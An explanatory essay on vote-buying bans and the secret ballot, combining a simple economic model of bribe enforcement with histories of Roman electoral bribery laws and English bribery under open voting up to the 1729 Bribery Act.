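# Bans on Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot as a Means of Enforcement

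## How a vote is bought, and why the buyer needs proof

Vote buying means giving or promising a voter something of value in return for voting a certain way. The payment may be cash, and parties in poor districts also hand out food, medicine, clothing or building materials. Roman legislators were already passing laws against electoral bribery in the second century BC, and most democracies forbid it today, but the bans have not ended it. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) cites a 2007 survey of 2,410 Nigerians in which 70% believed that vote buying happened all or most of the time during elections, and nearly 40% said that a close friend or relative had received an offer.

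The other remedy, the secret ballot, is much newer. Under the older practice of open voting, a voter spoke his choice aloud, raised a hand or handed in a party's recognisable ticket, so anyone nearby could learn how he voted. In 1856 the Australian colony of Victoria introduced an official, uniform ballot paper that listed all the candidates and that voters marked in private at the polling place. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, know of no country that still uses voice voting in national elections. Vote buying survived the secret ballot too. Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes (2004), in *Vote Buying in Argentina*, asked why a party pays for votes when the ballot is secret and people can take the gift and vote as they wish.

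### A bargain that no court will enforce

Buyers and sellers can usually trade without fully trusting each other because a cheated party can sue. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and promises, saw that this also helps the person making the promise. The LessWrong essay *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes his remark that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Where the law forbids vote buying, neither the buyer nor the seller has that power, because suing would mean admitting to the illegal sale.

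Both sides can cheat. If the buyer pays before the election, the voter can keep the money and vote as she likes. If he promises to pay afterwards, he can break the promise. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005), a study of party machines in Argentina, models this as a prisoners' dilemma. In its simplified payoffs, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other side gets 1. Both would rather trade than not, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no trade takes place if they deal only once.

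A trade can still work if the buyer can check how the seller voted, or if he trusts her to keep her word. He may also pay someone who would have voted as he wanted anyway, which makes the vote certain but gains him nothing at that election. Gans-Morse and colleagues call this "rewarding loyalists" and treat it as a way to maintain a long-term relationship.

The seller also has reasons to doubt the buyer. Stokes describes a working-class neighbourhood of Lima where a party with no local roots opened a soup kitchen shortly before the 1985 elections. The gift did not sway residents, who correctly predicted that the kitchen would close after polling day. Buyers do better when they intend to stay and have the voters' neighbours working for them.

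### What a weaker check costs the buyer

A small model with invented figures illustrates how much vote buying depends on the buyer's ability to check how the seller voted. It leaves out much that matters in real elections.

Let voting the buyer's way cost the seller *c*, the money value of her dislike of doing it. After the election the buyer gets some signal of how she voted, perhaps a poll watcher's glimpse of her paper or a neighbour's report. The signal is right with probability *q*. He pays a bribe *b* if it reads "complied" and nothing if it does not. A seller who complies therefore expects *qb* − *c*. A seller who votes as she pleases gets the money only when the signal is wrong, so she expects (1 − *q*)*b*. Complying pays her when

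*qb* − *c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*b*, which rearranges to *b* ≥ *c*/(2*q* − 1).

The buyer's expected payment to a seller who complies is *qb*. With *c* at $10:

| Chance that the signal is right (*q*) | Smallest bribe that works | Buyer's expected payment | Seller's expected gain, net of her $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| 0.75 | $20 | $15 | $5 |
| 0.6 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| 0.55 | $100 | $55 | $45 |
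| 0.5 | none | none | none |

A buyer who values the vote at $30 breaks even at *q* = 0.6 and won't buy if *q* is lower. At *q* = 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, so a seller who cheats is as likely to be paid as one who votes as promised. A larger bribe then rewards both equally, and no amount can make honesty worthwhile. The last column shows how much the buyer must overpay to make it worthwhile for the seller to keep her promise, which rises as his information gets worse. The going rate for bribes need not rise when the ballot becomes secret, since buyers may stop paying for choices and start paying smaller sums for something else.

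Buyers and sellers often meet again at the next election, so a buyer can enforce the deal even with a small chance of catching a defector. In Stokes's repeated version of the game, the party hands over the gift first, catches a defector with probability *p*, and never gives her anything again once it has caught her. One Peronist organiser, asked how she treated such people, answered, "He's dead. He died, forever." In the terms above, a voter sells if *c* is no more than λ*b*, where λ = *p*β/(1 − β + *p*β) and β is the weight she gives the next election relative to this one. If β = 0.9 and *c* = $10, a one-in-ten chance of detection sustains the trade with a gift of about $21 at each election, and a one-in-a-hundred chance needs about $121. If *p* is zero, λ is zero too, and the party can buy only those voters who do not care which side wins.

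A seller acts on her belief about how well the buyer can check her vote, even if that belief is wrong, and being offered a bribe may change it. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which a rival candidate's broker either did or did not offer them goods. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the broker's chance of discovering their vote at an average of 1.22 with the offer and 1.04 without it. The difference is modest and comes from a hypothetical election.

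Their laboratory game with 70 students in Abu Dhabi gave far larger effects. The candidate might or might not be able to monitor votes, and 83% of the students thought he could if he had made an offer, against 10% if he had not. An offer raised the estimated probability of a vote for him from 0.06 to 0.63. But a candidate who could not monitor votes had nothing to gain by bluffing, because an offer cost 40 tokens and switching a vote raised his chance of a 200-token prize from 0.4 to 0.6, which is worth exactly 40 tokens. With a smaller payment, bluffing would be profitable, and sensible voters would learn to discount the offer.

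### A penalty is a price, a missing check is not

A ban instead adds the risk of punishment to the trade and leaves *q* unchanged.

Suppose that voting is open, so that *q* = 1, and that buyer and seller each face a 1% chance of a $500 fine. The seller now wants $15 to cover her $10 cost and $5 expected fine. The buyer's own expected fine is also $5, so the vote costs him $20 in all, and he still buys it because it is worth $30 to him. To deter him, the state must raise the combined expected fines above $20, the difference between the vote's value to him and its cost to her. At the same odds of conviction, the two fines must total more than $2,000, or more than $29,000 if a close race raises the vote's value to $300. The state could instead raise the odds of conviction, but that requires witnesses, and both buyer and seller have reason to keep quiet.

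When *q* is 0.5, no payment makes the voter more likely to deliver her vote, whether it is worth $30 or $3,000 to the buyer. Secrecy differs from a penalty in this way, because a rich enough buyer can afford the penalty.

Secrecy is seldom perfect, however, and when it is partial, a ban and the secret ballot reinforce each other. A buyer who breaks even at *q* = 0.6 will quit if a ban adds even a dollar of expected fine. A ban also covers payments that secrecy cannot prevent, such as money for staying at home, because anybody can see who turns up at a polling station. Expected costs do change in practice. *All Eyes on Them*, by Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro, describes a field experiment in Colombia that used Facebook advertisements, sent to over four million potential voters, to encourage reports of electoral irregularities. Reports rose, irregularities fell, and candidates who depended on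 irregularities lost vote share. Because the experiment covered electoral misconduct in general, it is better evidence for the principle of deterrence than for any effect on vote buying alone.

### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

If a law gives every voter a private booth but lets her show her marked ballot to anyone she likes, a buyer can ask to see it and pay on the spot. In the model, this returns *q* to 1 and the price to $10, even though she still votes in private. The law also harms voters who don't want to sell. An employer who asks to see his workers' ballots will draw his own conclusion about anyone who refuses, so refusing protects a worker only if her coworkers could not have shown their ballots either.

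In 1961 the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan separated two requirements of ballot secrecy, and Teorell and colleagues use his passage as their definition. The voter must be able to hide her choice from people she does not want to know it, and she must be unable to prove it to people she wants to tell. The second requirement makes secrecy compulsory, meaning that the voter cannot waive it. It is the stranger of the two because it restricts the person it protects, and countries have been laxer about it. Teorell and colleagues point out that Swedish voters could pick up their party's ballot paper in full view inside the polling station, which fails Rokkan's second test, although nobody in Sweden suspected systematic abuse.

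Anything that lets a voter prove her vote to somebody else is a receipt, whether or not it was meant as one. Designers of electronic voting systems face the same problem, because a record that lets a voter check her own vote may also prove it to a buyer. The textbook *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes this as a tension between verification and ballot secrecy. Cryptographers call a system receipt-free if it gives voters no such proof even when they want it.

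John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought voting was a public duty, which a citizen should perform "under the eye and criticism of the public". Some recent theorists also worry that secrecy lets people vote carelessly or selfishly. Engelen and Nys, whose 2013 proposal Teorell and colleagues discuss, would keep secrecy on election day but give each voter a 1% chance of being summoned to a small assembly, where their vote would be revealed and they would have to defend it. By the repeated-game arithmetic above, a buyer who could check only one voter in a hundred would have to give about $121 for a $10 vote, so the plan might well add scrutiny without bringing back vote buying. Teorell and colleagues like the idea in principle but seriously doubt that it would work in practice.

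### Ways round secrecy

A buyer who cannot see individual votes can use result-contingent payment, which depends on a group's published result. Roman candidates already did this. If five voters share a polling station and the buyer has promised to pay them all for five votes, the result will reveal a single defection. Among five hundred voters, one defection is hard to detect. Rueda (2017), in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, argues that the method secures compliance only where results for small groups are available, and finds that vote buying in Colombia is less common where polling stations are larger on average. That is a correlation, and places with small stations may well differ in other ways. Publishing only large totals also has a drawback, since results by polling station let independent observers check the count, as Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025) note in *Do More Disaggregated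 Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*

The buyer can also pay for attendance, which remains visible. Turnout buying means paying likely supporters to vote, and abstention buying means paying likely opponents to stay at home, as party agents did in rural New York. Gans-Morse and colleagues give the example of a party with $100 to spend on a dozen citizens. Changing an opponent's vote is worth two net votes, one gained and one taken from the other side, and every other purchase is worth one. If the party can check compliance perfectly, its best plan gains eight net votes. It pays two opponents $10 and $40 to switch, two supporters $10 and $20 to turn out, one opponent $10 to stay at home, and one unsympathetic non-voter $10 to come and vote its way.

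When *q* = 0.6, as in the table above, every payment that depends on the choice in the booth costs three times as much. The $40 vote then costs $120, which the party can't afford. It can now gain at most six net votes, and one way to do so is to spend $40 instead of $10 on keeping opponents at home. The paper's general model yields the same shift towards buying turnout and abstention. It also implies that compulsory voting, which prevents much of this trade, shifts money back to buying vote choices. In a survey across the Americas that the paper cites, 10.9% of respondents in countries with compulsory voting reported offers for their votes, against 5.3% elsewhere, though those countries also differ in many other ways.

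Gifts can also work through goodwill, without any check on the vote. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* observes that people who take money from a neighbour may feel bound to vote as they promised. The model leaves out conscience, but it can be added by replacing *c* with *c* − *g* throughout, where *g* is the seller's loss from breaking her word. A seller whose *g* exceeds her *c* will then vote as promised even at *q* = 0.5.

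The most direct way for a buyer to get around ballot secrecy is to have voters bring out proof of how they voted. Parties in the Philippines have given voters carbon paper to copy their ballots, and parties in Italy have lent them camera phones. Where parties print the ballots, an agent can give a voter the party's ballot and drive her to the polls before she can swap it. An Argentine organiser told Stokes that this was why the ballot was handed over in the taxi, and that only a "really sneaky" voter would change it inside the booth.

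## Rome: bribery laws and the written ballot, 181 to 18 BC

The Roman Republic elected its magistrates every year, and a consul or praetor could usually expect a province to govern afterwards. Romans called the improper pursuit of votes *ambitus*, from a verb meaning "to go around", because candidates went around asking citizens for support. Bribery was the main offence, though the word also came to cover hired crowds, free dinners and shows put on too close to an election. Between 181 and 18 BC the Romans passed about nine laws against ambitus. In the same period they replaced the spoken vote with a written, secret one, so bribery laws and the secret ballot were in force together for more than a century.

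### The laws against ambitus

What counted as ambitus changed with each law, and little but a date survives for the earliest of them. Montgomery (2005), in *Ambitus*, collects what ancient writers report:

| Date (BC) | Law | Known contents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | Lex Baebia (or Cornelia Baebia) | None for certain | A notice in the historian Livy |
| 159 | Lex Cornelia Fulvia | None for certain | A later summary of Livy |
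| 81 | Lex Cornelia, under the dictator Sulla | Ten-year ban from office | One ancient commentary on Cicero; the date is disputed |
| 67 | Lex Calpurnia | Loss of office, a permanent ban from office, a fine | Fairly good, though the two main accounts of its passage conflict |
| 67–63 | Lex Fabia | A limit on a candidate's paid attendants | Brief mentions in Cicero |
| 63 | Lex Tullia | Ten years' exile; no gladiatorial shows in the two years before standing | Good, mostly from Cicero, its proposer |
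| 55 | Lex Licinia | A ban on using organised clubs to deliver votes | Mostly one speech by Cicero |
| 52 | Lex Pompeia | Permanent exile, probably with loss of property | Several ancient writers |
| 18 | Lex Julia | Five-year ban from office and a fine | A later historian and the legal collections |

The Greek historian Polybius, who lived through the middle of the second century BC, wrote that bribery for office carried the death penalty at Rome. He could have meant either of the first two laws. Montgomery thinks few politicians suffered the penalty, since a Roman on a capital charge could go into exile before the verdict. The first law achieved little. A later chronicler wrote that the elections were thoroughly corrupt by 166 BC.

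The third law is uncertain because the ancient commentator who mentions its ten-year ban calls it only a "Cornelian" law, and both Sulla and one of the consuls of 159 BC belonged to the Cornelian clan. Montgomery attributes the law to Sulla. Lintott (1990), in *Electoral Bribery in The Roman Republic*, mentions a rival theory that Sulla passed no such law, and finds it no more plausible than the usual one.

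The struggle over the law of 67 BC is much better documented. A tribune, Gaius Cornelius, proposed heavier penalties for candidates and for *divisores*, the agents who distributed candidates' money among the voters. The senate wanted something milder and had the consul Calpurnius Piso draft it. Piso had himself faced a bribery charge the year before, and Montgomery believes that he was guilty and bribed his way out. Crowds rioted because his bill did nothing about the *divisores*. He seems to have added them to the bill, because they then drove him out of the forum, and he had to come back with a bodyguard to get the law passed.

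Four years later Marcus Tullius Cicero, the orator whose speeches and letters are the main source for Roman elections in this period, carried the lex Tullia as consul. Its only surviving clause has been reconstructed from two of his speeches. As printed in *Lex Tullia de Ambitu*, the clause forbids a man to give gladiatorial shows in any two-year period in which he is standing for office or is about to, unless a will sets the date. Later that year Cicero defended a consul-elect, Lucius Murena, against a charge of ambitus, arguing that Murena had broken no law. He had room to argue this because friends could entertain voters on a candidate's behalf at little risk.

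The line between bribery and ordinary generosity was hard to draw. An election handbook attributed to Cicero's brother Quintus, probably from 64 BC, recommends holding public banquets tribe by tribe. But in 63 BC the senate declared that candidates who gave dinners to the public at large were breaking the Calpurnian law. Kleinman (2012), in *Ambitus in the Late Roman Republic (80-50 B.C.)*, therefore defines ambitus as an exaggerated form of traditional canvassing and doubts that Romans thought of it as corruption.

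Montgomery cites a count of 48 known cases of ambitus. Of these, 37 came to trial, with 18 convictions, 17 acquittals and two unknown verdicts. A candidate who reached court therefore had about an even chance of acquittal, but most bribes never led to a trial, and jurors took bribes too. Defeated candidates had begun to prosecute the winners in the hope of taking their places, so candidates often used the law as another way to compete for office.

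The rewards of office were also large enough to justify the risk. Marcus Scaurus returned from governing a province in 54 BC and stood for the consulship while charged with extortion. His prosecutors feared that he would buy the office with the stolen money, gain immunity by entering it before the trial, and then rob another province. A man with such prospects could easily afford a fine, which may be why legislators moved from fines to exile.

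The general Pompey introduced the harshest law in 52 BC, during his third consulship. It allowed prosecutions for offences going back almost twenty years and limited trials to five days. Pompey stationed soldiers near the court, and they killed some of the crowd that disrupted one trial. He used the law against his enemies but interceded for his friends. In 49 BC he recalled the men exiled under the law because he needed them to fight Julius Caesar.

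The lex Julia of 18 BC is the first law known to have lightened the penalties for bribery. By then Augustus, the first emperor, was deciding who held the high offices, so candidates had much less to gain by buying votes. He also paid 1,000 sesterces to each member of the two tribes he belonged to. Justinian's *Digest*, a collection of legal writings from the sixth century AD, says that the law no longer applied in the city because the emperor, rather than the people, chose the magistrates.

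### From the spoken vote to the written tablet

Roman citizens voted in groups, and the majority in each group decided its single vote. One kind of assembly used the 35 tribes, districts in which citizens were registered. Another, which elected the consuls and praetors, used 193 centuries graded by wealth. Until 139 BC the members of a group came forward one by one and spoke their choices aloud to a teller, so anyone listening could easily learn how each member voted. Yakobson (1995), in *Secret Ballot and Its Effects in the Late Roman Republic*, cites the historian Ursula Hall's contrast with Athens, where the whole assembly voted at once by show of hands.

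Before the written ballot, a Roman's patron, his landlord or his commander in the next war might hear him vote. Yakobson finds only two open threats against voters in the sources, both directed at soldiers or veterans, but threats were hardly necessary when a voter's superiors could hear him.

Four laws introduced the written ballot. The Gabinian law applied it to elections in 139 BC, and the Cassian law of 137 BC extended it to most trials before the people. A law of 131 BC extended it to votes on legislation, and another of 107 BC to trials for treason. In an election, the voter needed only to write the initials of his chosen candidates on a tablet. In votes on laws and in trials, officials handed out tablets marked with a letter for each possible answer. The voter then walked along a raised gangway and dropped his tablet into a basket.

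The gangways were a weak point, because important men could stand on them and inspect or pester the voters. In 119 BC Gaius Marius, then a tribune, carried a law that narrowed them, presumably so that voters had to pass in single file with no room for anyone else. The senate resisted until Marius threatened to arrest the consul who led the opposition. Other laws forbade anyone to look at a tablet or to accost and question a voter. These rules came close to compulsory secrecy, since they barred others from looking at a vote even if the voter didn't mind.

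### Did the ballot matter?

Several historians have doubted that the ballot changed much. Erich Gruen pointed out that the laws passed with little resistance and that no source records an attempt to repeal them. William Harris argued that few Romans could read, so the reformers must have expected only a prosperous minority to use the tablets. Hall accepts that later Romans saw the ballot laws as a victory for democracy, but thinks the first was meant mainly to protect relatively well-off voters in the assembly of centuries.

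Yakobson answers by citing Roman writing. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Laws*, his brother Quintus complains that "the ballot law has deprived the optimates of all their influence"; the optimates defended the senate's authority. Elsewhere, Cicero lists the Cassian law and Tiberius Gracchus's land law among the measures that the people and the leading men fought over. He also reports that a tribune, with a consul's help, opposed the Cassian law for a long time. On literacy, Yakobson replies that voters needed very little of it to write a few initials. He adds that the Gabinian law also covered elections in the tribes, where wealth counted for much less.

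Most of this testimony is late, and Cicero wrote Quintus as an out-and-out conservative, as Yakobson acknowledges. It is still good evidence that men who lived under the written ballot in the first century BC thought it mattered, but it is much weaker evidence of what the reformers of 139 BC intended, which is Hall's question.

Gruen also suggested that nobles soon found ways round the secrecy. Cicero's dialogue does mention laws against peering at ballots, which implies that people did so. But Yakobson points out that Cicero wanted to repeal those laws, which would have been pointless if they did not work. The last decades of the Republic are fairly well documented, yet Yakobson finds no report from them of anyone trying to discover how a citizen had voted. He warns that arguments from silence are risky, but this one is stronger than most because the sources report so many other kinds of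 electoral cheating.

One story suggests that voters trusted the ballot even under a dictator. Caesar removed two tribunes from office after they took a royal diadem off his statue. At the next consular elections a great many citizens wrote the two men's names on their tablets.

Nobles kept winning most of the high offices, which some scholars take as proof that the ballot had little effect. Yakobson replies that nobles ran as individuals, mostly against each other, and each wanted to win even if his rival was also a noble. Once a candidate could no longer count even on his own clients, he had to work harder for everyone's vote.

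### More bribery after the ballot

Supporters of the ballot apparently expected it to reduce bribery. Cicero mentions this idea but is sceptical, because in his view no law had yet stopped bribery. Yakobson grants that the idea was plausible but argues that candidates responded to the ballot by paying more.

When Romans voted aloud, a candidate could pressure a voter, or promise him money and pay after hearing his vote. Once the ballot hid the vote, the candidate had to pay beforehand and hope that the voter would be grateful. Voters could accept money from every candidate, so each candidate had to offer enough to compete with his rivals. He also had to pay men who would never turn up. Cicero describes a voter whose ballot lets him "wear a smooth brow while it cloaks the secrets of his heart" and promise whatever anybody asks. After Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, its politicians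 similarly complained about voters who took bribes from both sides.

In the terms of the simple bribery model, the buyer's signal of how a man had voted was now no better than chance, so a bribe could work only by making the voter uncomfortable about letting down a benefactor. That discomfort had less effect when a voter had several benefactors. Cicero noticed that the feeling could also turn against the payers. Men used to taking bribes, he said, were most bitter towards candidates whose money they thought somebody had kept from them. They had come to regard the payment as their due.

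The candidates would have been better off if they had all stopped bribing voters. Yakobson compares such an agreement to one among businessmen to restrain trade, and thinks that the ruling class lacked the discipline for it. The buyers of votes were tempted to cheat one another, much as buyer and seller are. Lintott notes that the candidates for the tribunate did agree to do without bribery in 54 BC. Candidates for the consulship spent heavily that year, and Cicero took a rise in interest rates, from one-third to two-thirds of one per cent a month, as a sign of how much the bribers were borrowing.

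In his campaign for the consulship of 52 BC, Titus Milo openly gave 1,000 asses, or 250 sesterces, to each voter in the tribes, according to an ancient commentator on Cicero. He can't have reached every registered citizen, but Yakobson thinks much of the money probably went to men who would have stayed at home, or who would have taken it and voted for somebody else.

Cicero's election as aedile, a lower magistracy, in 70 BC is a better test of whether money controlled votes. He was prosecuting Gaius Verres, a former governor of Sicily, for extortion, and he claimed that Verres had sent ten baskets of Sicilian money to the divisores to defeat him. Some of these agents doubted that they could do it, and Cicero won. Yakobson infers that many voters kept the money and voted for him anyway. This seems likely, but the only account is Cicero's, and he had good reason to exaggerate the size of the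 bribe and make his victory look impressive.

These cases show that bribery flourished under a secret ballot, but it is harder to say whether the ballot caused the increase. They all date from 70 BC or later, two generations after the Gabinian law, and there are no sums from the time of the spoken vote to compare with theirs. The laws of 181 and 159 BC show that bribery was already a worry while voting was still spoken. Yakobson also names other causes, since the empire had made Roman politicians much richer and many poor farmers had moved to the city, some of them still registered in rural tribes where their votes counted for more. Kleinman adds that Sulla's reforms sharpened the competition for office. Lintott is more cautious than Yakobson and thinks the Roman ballot, like the British one, probably did more against intimidation than against bribery. He does think it arguable that in some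 societies bribery loosens the ties between voters and the powerful, which is close to Yakobson's view that the money set voters free.

More basically, Kleinman doubts that candidates were buying poor men's votes at all. In the assembly of centuries, the cavalry had 18 votes and the richest class of the infantry had 80, which together made a majority of the 193. He also accepts a low estimate of turnout, about 2% of citizens. He argues that gifts displayed a candidate's wealth and rank, and showed respect for the idea that the people were sovereign. *Rural voters in Roman elections* favors Yakobson's view that participation was high. Yakobson also argues that rich voters disagreed with each other, so the poorer centuries often mattered, and Kleinman concedes part of this. Kleinman's theory explains the banquets and games reasonably well, but it is less able to explain why some candidates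 offered a fortune for the vote of a single century.

### Paying a tribe for its result

The ballot hid each citizen's choice, but officials announced the result of each century or tribe, so a candidate could still pay a whole group for its result. In 54 BC two candidates for the consulship promised as much as ten million sesterces to the century that voted first. This century was chosen by lot from the richest infantry class, and the others heard its result before they voted, so it strongly influenced their votes.

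Such a bargain needs trust on both sides, and the Romans used specialists to arrange it. Brewminate, a history website, describes three kinds of agent. *Interpretes* made the deal, *sequestres* held the money until it was due, and *divisores* paid it out. Having a neutral person hold the money protected voters against a candidate who won and then refused to pay.

In 61 BC the tribune Marcus Aufidius Lurco proposed a law that would have left a candidate unpunished if he promised a tribe money and did not pay. If he did pay, he would owe each tribe 3,000 sesterces for life. Cicero joked that the politician Publius Clodius had already been obeying this law, since he usually promised money and did not pay. The senate approved the proposal, but the people apparently never voted on it.

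Scholars disagree about the size of the penalty. If the candidate paid the 3,000 sesterces once to each of the 35 tribes, the total was 105,000, about 1% of the sum promised to a single century in 54 BC. Lintott thinks this is far too small a penalty unless the candidate had to pay it every year. Montgomery takes the text to mean that the candidate had to pay every living member of every tribe, which nobody could have afforded.

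Yakobson finds it odd that a law against bribery should excuse promises, which could sway voters by themselves. He tentatively suggests that the politicians were protecting themselves against voters who broke the bargain. If a tribe let a candidate down, he could keep his money and had committed no crime. The proposal may also have had a more innocent purpose, which was to make voters distrust bribers. A candidate who would be punished only for paying has a good reason to break his promise after he has won, and voters who knew this would stop believing promises, making votes harder to buy. No ancient source explains what Lurco had in mind.

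Paying voters by their group's result gave each man little reason to vote as asked when the group was large. Suppose a candidate promises 1,000 asses to every member of a tribe if it votes for him, and one man's vote has a 1% chance of deciding the tribe's result. Voting as asked raises that man's expected payment by only 10 asses. If voting against the candidate is worth more than that to him, he will do so, and he will still collect the money if the tribe votes for the candidate.

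The make-up of the tribes caused a second difficulty for candidates who bought votes. Four tribes each covered a large part of the city. The other 31 were nominally rural, but by the late Republic only three of them were continuous territories. Some consisted of five or six separate districts in different parts of Italy, and their members also included people who lived in Rome. When officials announced a tribe's vote, a candidate could not tell which town or neighbourhood had supported him. He therefore could not pay a loyal village while withholding money from its disloyal neighbour, or hold a local notable responsible for how his people voted.

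Yakobson believes that most Roman bribes were therefore paid in advance and that few depended on the result. Candidates could more easily make conditional deals with the smaller centuries of the rich, and the largest recorded promise of this kind went to one of them.

### Trying to get the proof back

In *On the Laws*, Cicero says that no method of voting could be better than open declaration, but he doubts that the people would give up the written ballot. As a compromise, he proposes that votes be "open to the optimates, free to the plebs". Citizens would keep the ballot as a guarantee of their liberty, provided that they willingly showed it to the best and most eminent men. He would also repeal the laws that forbade anyone to look at a ballot or question a voter.

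The Latin is ambiguous about whether citizens would have to show their tablets or only be allowed to. Yakobson prefers the second reading, since compulsory display would leave nothing of the secrecy that Cicero claimed to be preserving. But he points out that the distinction would have made little practical difference, because a voter who refused to show his tablet to a powerful man would in effect be admitting that he had voted against the man's wishes.

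Cicero presents the plan as a way for ordinary people to earn the goodwill of leading citizens. It would also have helped bribers a good deal, which he does not discuss. Leading citizens were the people who stood for office, and they could have asked to see a voter's tablet to check a vote they had paid for.

In the criminal courts, where juries also voted by tablet, some bribers may have used marked tablets to check votes without changing the law. From about 122 BC a magistrate published the names of possible jurors every year, which kept out unqualified men but also gave a defendant's friends a list of people to approach. The law that set up the first of these juries required jurors to bare their arms and hold up their tablets before dropping them into the urn, evidently to prevent tampering. Cicero nevertheless refers to tablets with improper wax at a trial before that of Verres. In his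 case against Verres he boasts that the jurors will not tolerate any mark, colour or smudge on theirs.

He does not explain how the trick worked, but the conference abstract *How to Bribe a Roman Jury* offers a reconstruction. Before the bribed jurors entered the court, agents gave them tablets, each with its own small mark on the edge. After the vote, when the crowd had gone, the agents could find each tablet in the urn and see whether the juror had voted as agreed. If this is right, the marks restored the proof of a juror's vote that the written ballot had taken away.

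The reconstruction is plausible, but Cicero's remarks would also fit other schemes, and earlier scholars have explained the strange wax differently. The method would at least have been practical in a court. Under Pompey's rules of 52 BC, 51 jurors gave the verdict, so a briber could have marked every tablet and remembered whose it was, which nobody could have done for a whole tribe.

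## English bribery laws under open voting, 1696 to 1868

Until 1872, English electors declared their votes in public, so anyone who bought votes had nearly complete proof of how the people they paid had voted. Roman candidates in the last century of the Republic, by contrast, paid voters whose tablets they could not read. Parliament passed one law after another against bribery, and for more than 170 years the ban on vote buying operated without the help of a secret ballot.

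### Voting in front of witnesses

In many constituencies, electors raised their hands for each candidate and the losing side gave up. Otherwise it could demand a poll, in which clerks recorded each elector's choice separately. History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot* describes the procedure. The voter entered a booth beside the hustings, a wooden platform in a central place, gave his name, address and employment, and named the candidate he wanted. A clerk wrote this down while the candidates' agents watched. The crowd outside heard running totals at regular intervals.

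In 1696, Parliament made a written record of votes compulsory at county polls with *An Act for the further regulating Elections of Members* (Statutes of the Realm). Sheriffs had to take the poll in an open or public place. Their clerks swore to write down each voter's name, the location of the land that entitled him to vote, and the candidate he chose. Every candidate could name an inspector to watch each clerk. Sheriffs and mayors also had to give a copy of the poll to anyone who asked, charging only for the writing, and an officer who wilfully broke this rule had to pay the injured person £500.

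Parliament was trying to stop officials from falsifying results, and a public record of votes makes that harder. But the official record also showed a briber which voters had kept their promises, and he had to pay only for a clerk's time to get it.

Printers also sold these lists to the public as poll books. Green, in *Poll Books*, dates the first printed one in England to an Essex by-election of 1694 and suggests that a typical borough poll book cost sixpence. Agents used them to canvass at the next election, and partisans used them for "exclusive dealing", which meant buying only from tradesmen who had voted for their side. The defeated candidate at Banbury in 1835 swore to publish a "black book" of voters' names and trades, so that farmers would know whom to avoid.

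The books contained mistakes, and some voters wrote to the newspapers to complain that a printed list had misreported their votes. These mistakes hardly mattered to a briber whose agent had stood beside the clerk and heard the vote, so *q* in the simple bribery model was very nearly 1.

### What a vote cost

Vote buying is easy to trace in the Cornish borough of Grampound because it had so few voters. According to ECPPEC's *Bribery*, part of a research project on eighteenth-century elections, Sir Christopher Hawkins paid £50 a man there before he sold his influence over the borough to Sir Manasseh Lopes in 1815. At the general election of 1818, Lopes's agent paid 40 voters £35 each, or £1,400 in all. John Innes and Alexander Robertson won the borough's two seats. A scrutiny, a check of the votes after the poll, found that 33 of their 36 supporters had taken Lopes's money. If all 33 were among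 the 40, more than four in five voted as agreed, and each vote Lopes received cost him about £42.

John Teed, a defeated candidate, then petitioned Parliament to overturn the result. The winners offered him £7,800 to drop the petition, more than five times what all the votes had cost. They evidently thought he was a greater danger to them than the forty men who had sold their votes. Teed refused, and he was the chief witness when a court convicted Lopes and 23 electors of bribery in 1819. The Commons rejected his petition, but Parliament took away Grampound's seats in 1821.

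Liverpool had a far larger market for votes. William Ewart narrowly beat John Evelyn Denison at a by-election there in 1830. In a copy of the poll book now in the Liverpool archives, somebody wrote the amount each man had received, from £5 to £40, beside his name, and a total of £19,602 on the back. The payments noted in another copy, in the British Library, add up to more than £22,000. According to ECPPEC, thousands of voters received payments, so the average must have been below £10 and the £40 votes were exceptional.

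The usual figure for the contest is £100,000. ECPPEC gives this as the total cost, while History Today reports an allegation that the two candidates spent that much on bribes alone. The annotated books record only about a fifth of that amount, though they may omit much of what Denison's side paid.

Several men with a sum beside their names had voted for Denison, and ECPPEC believes they had first accepted Ewart's money. Ewart's agents knew which men had cheated them, but they had already paid.

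Running totals also affected the price of a vote, because agents and voters knew how close the race was. In extreme cases, a man who held out until the last moments of a tight poll could get £100 or more.

A select committee of the Commons found Ewart guilty and declared the election void. Two years later about 1,300 Liverpool freemen took bribes of between £10 and £60. The Commons then passed a bill to disfranchise the borough, but it failed in the Lords.

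### What each law added

Parliament passed the law usually called the Treating Act in 1696, in the same session in which it ordered clerks to write down every vote. It appears in the Statutes of the Realm as *An Act for preventing Charge and Expence in Elections of Members*. After the Crown issued the writ for an election, candidates could not give or promise voters money, meat, drink or entertainment. A winner who did so lost the seat. This penalty did not affect losing candidates, and the Act set none for the voters who ate and drank.

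The 1696 act also left candidates free to be generous before the writ was issued, and voters expected them to be. According to ECPPEC, a candidate who did not treat might seem miserly or disrespectful. At Hindon in Wiltshire, voters went to an inn in February 1773 and collected five guineas each (a guinea was slightly more than a pound) for an election held in 1774. They signed notes of hand, as if they were borrowing the money. The notes disguised the bribe and may also have helped enforce it. Neither side could sue over a bribe, but a lender could sue on a note, so a voter who broke the bargain risked having to repay his "loan".

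The Bribery Act of 1729 was much tougher. Anyone who gave or took money, a job or any other reward for voting or for staying away owed £500 for each offence. He also permanently lost the right to vote and to hold office in his town, "as if such person was naturally dead". Any person could sue for the £500. The officer in charge had to read the whole Act aloud at the start of each election.

These penalties were large compared with the bribes. At £500 an offence, Lopes's 40 payments, which totalled £1,400, exposed him to £20,000 in fines. If a vote was worth £100 to a candidate and the voter would have sold it for as little as £10, the sale gave the two of them a gain of £90 to divide and exposed them to combined fines of £1,000. A 9% chance of conviction would have cancelled that gain, even without counting the lost right to vote. The scale of bribery at Liverpool suggests that bribers thought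 the chance was much lower.

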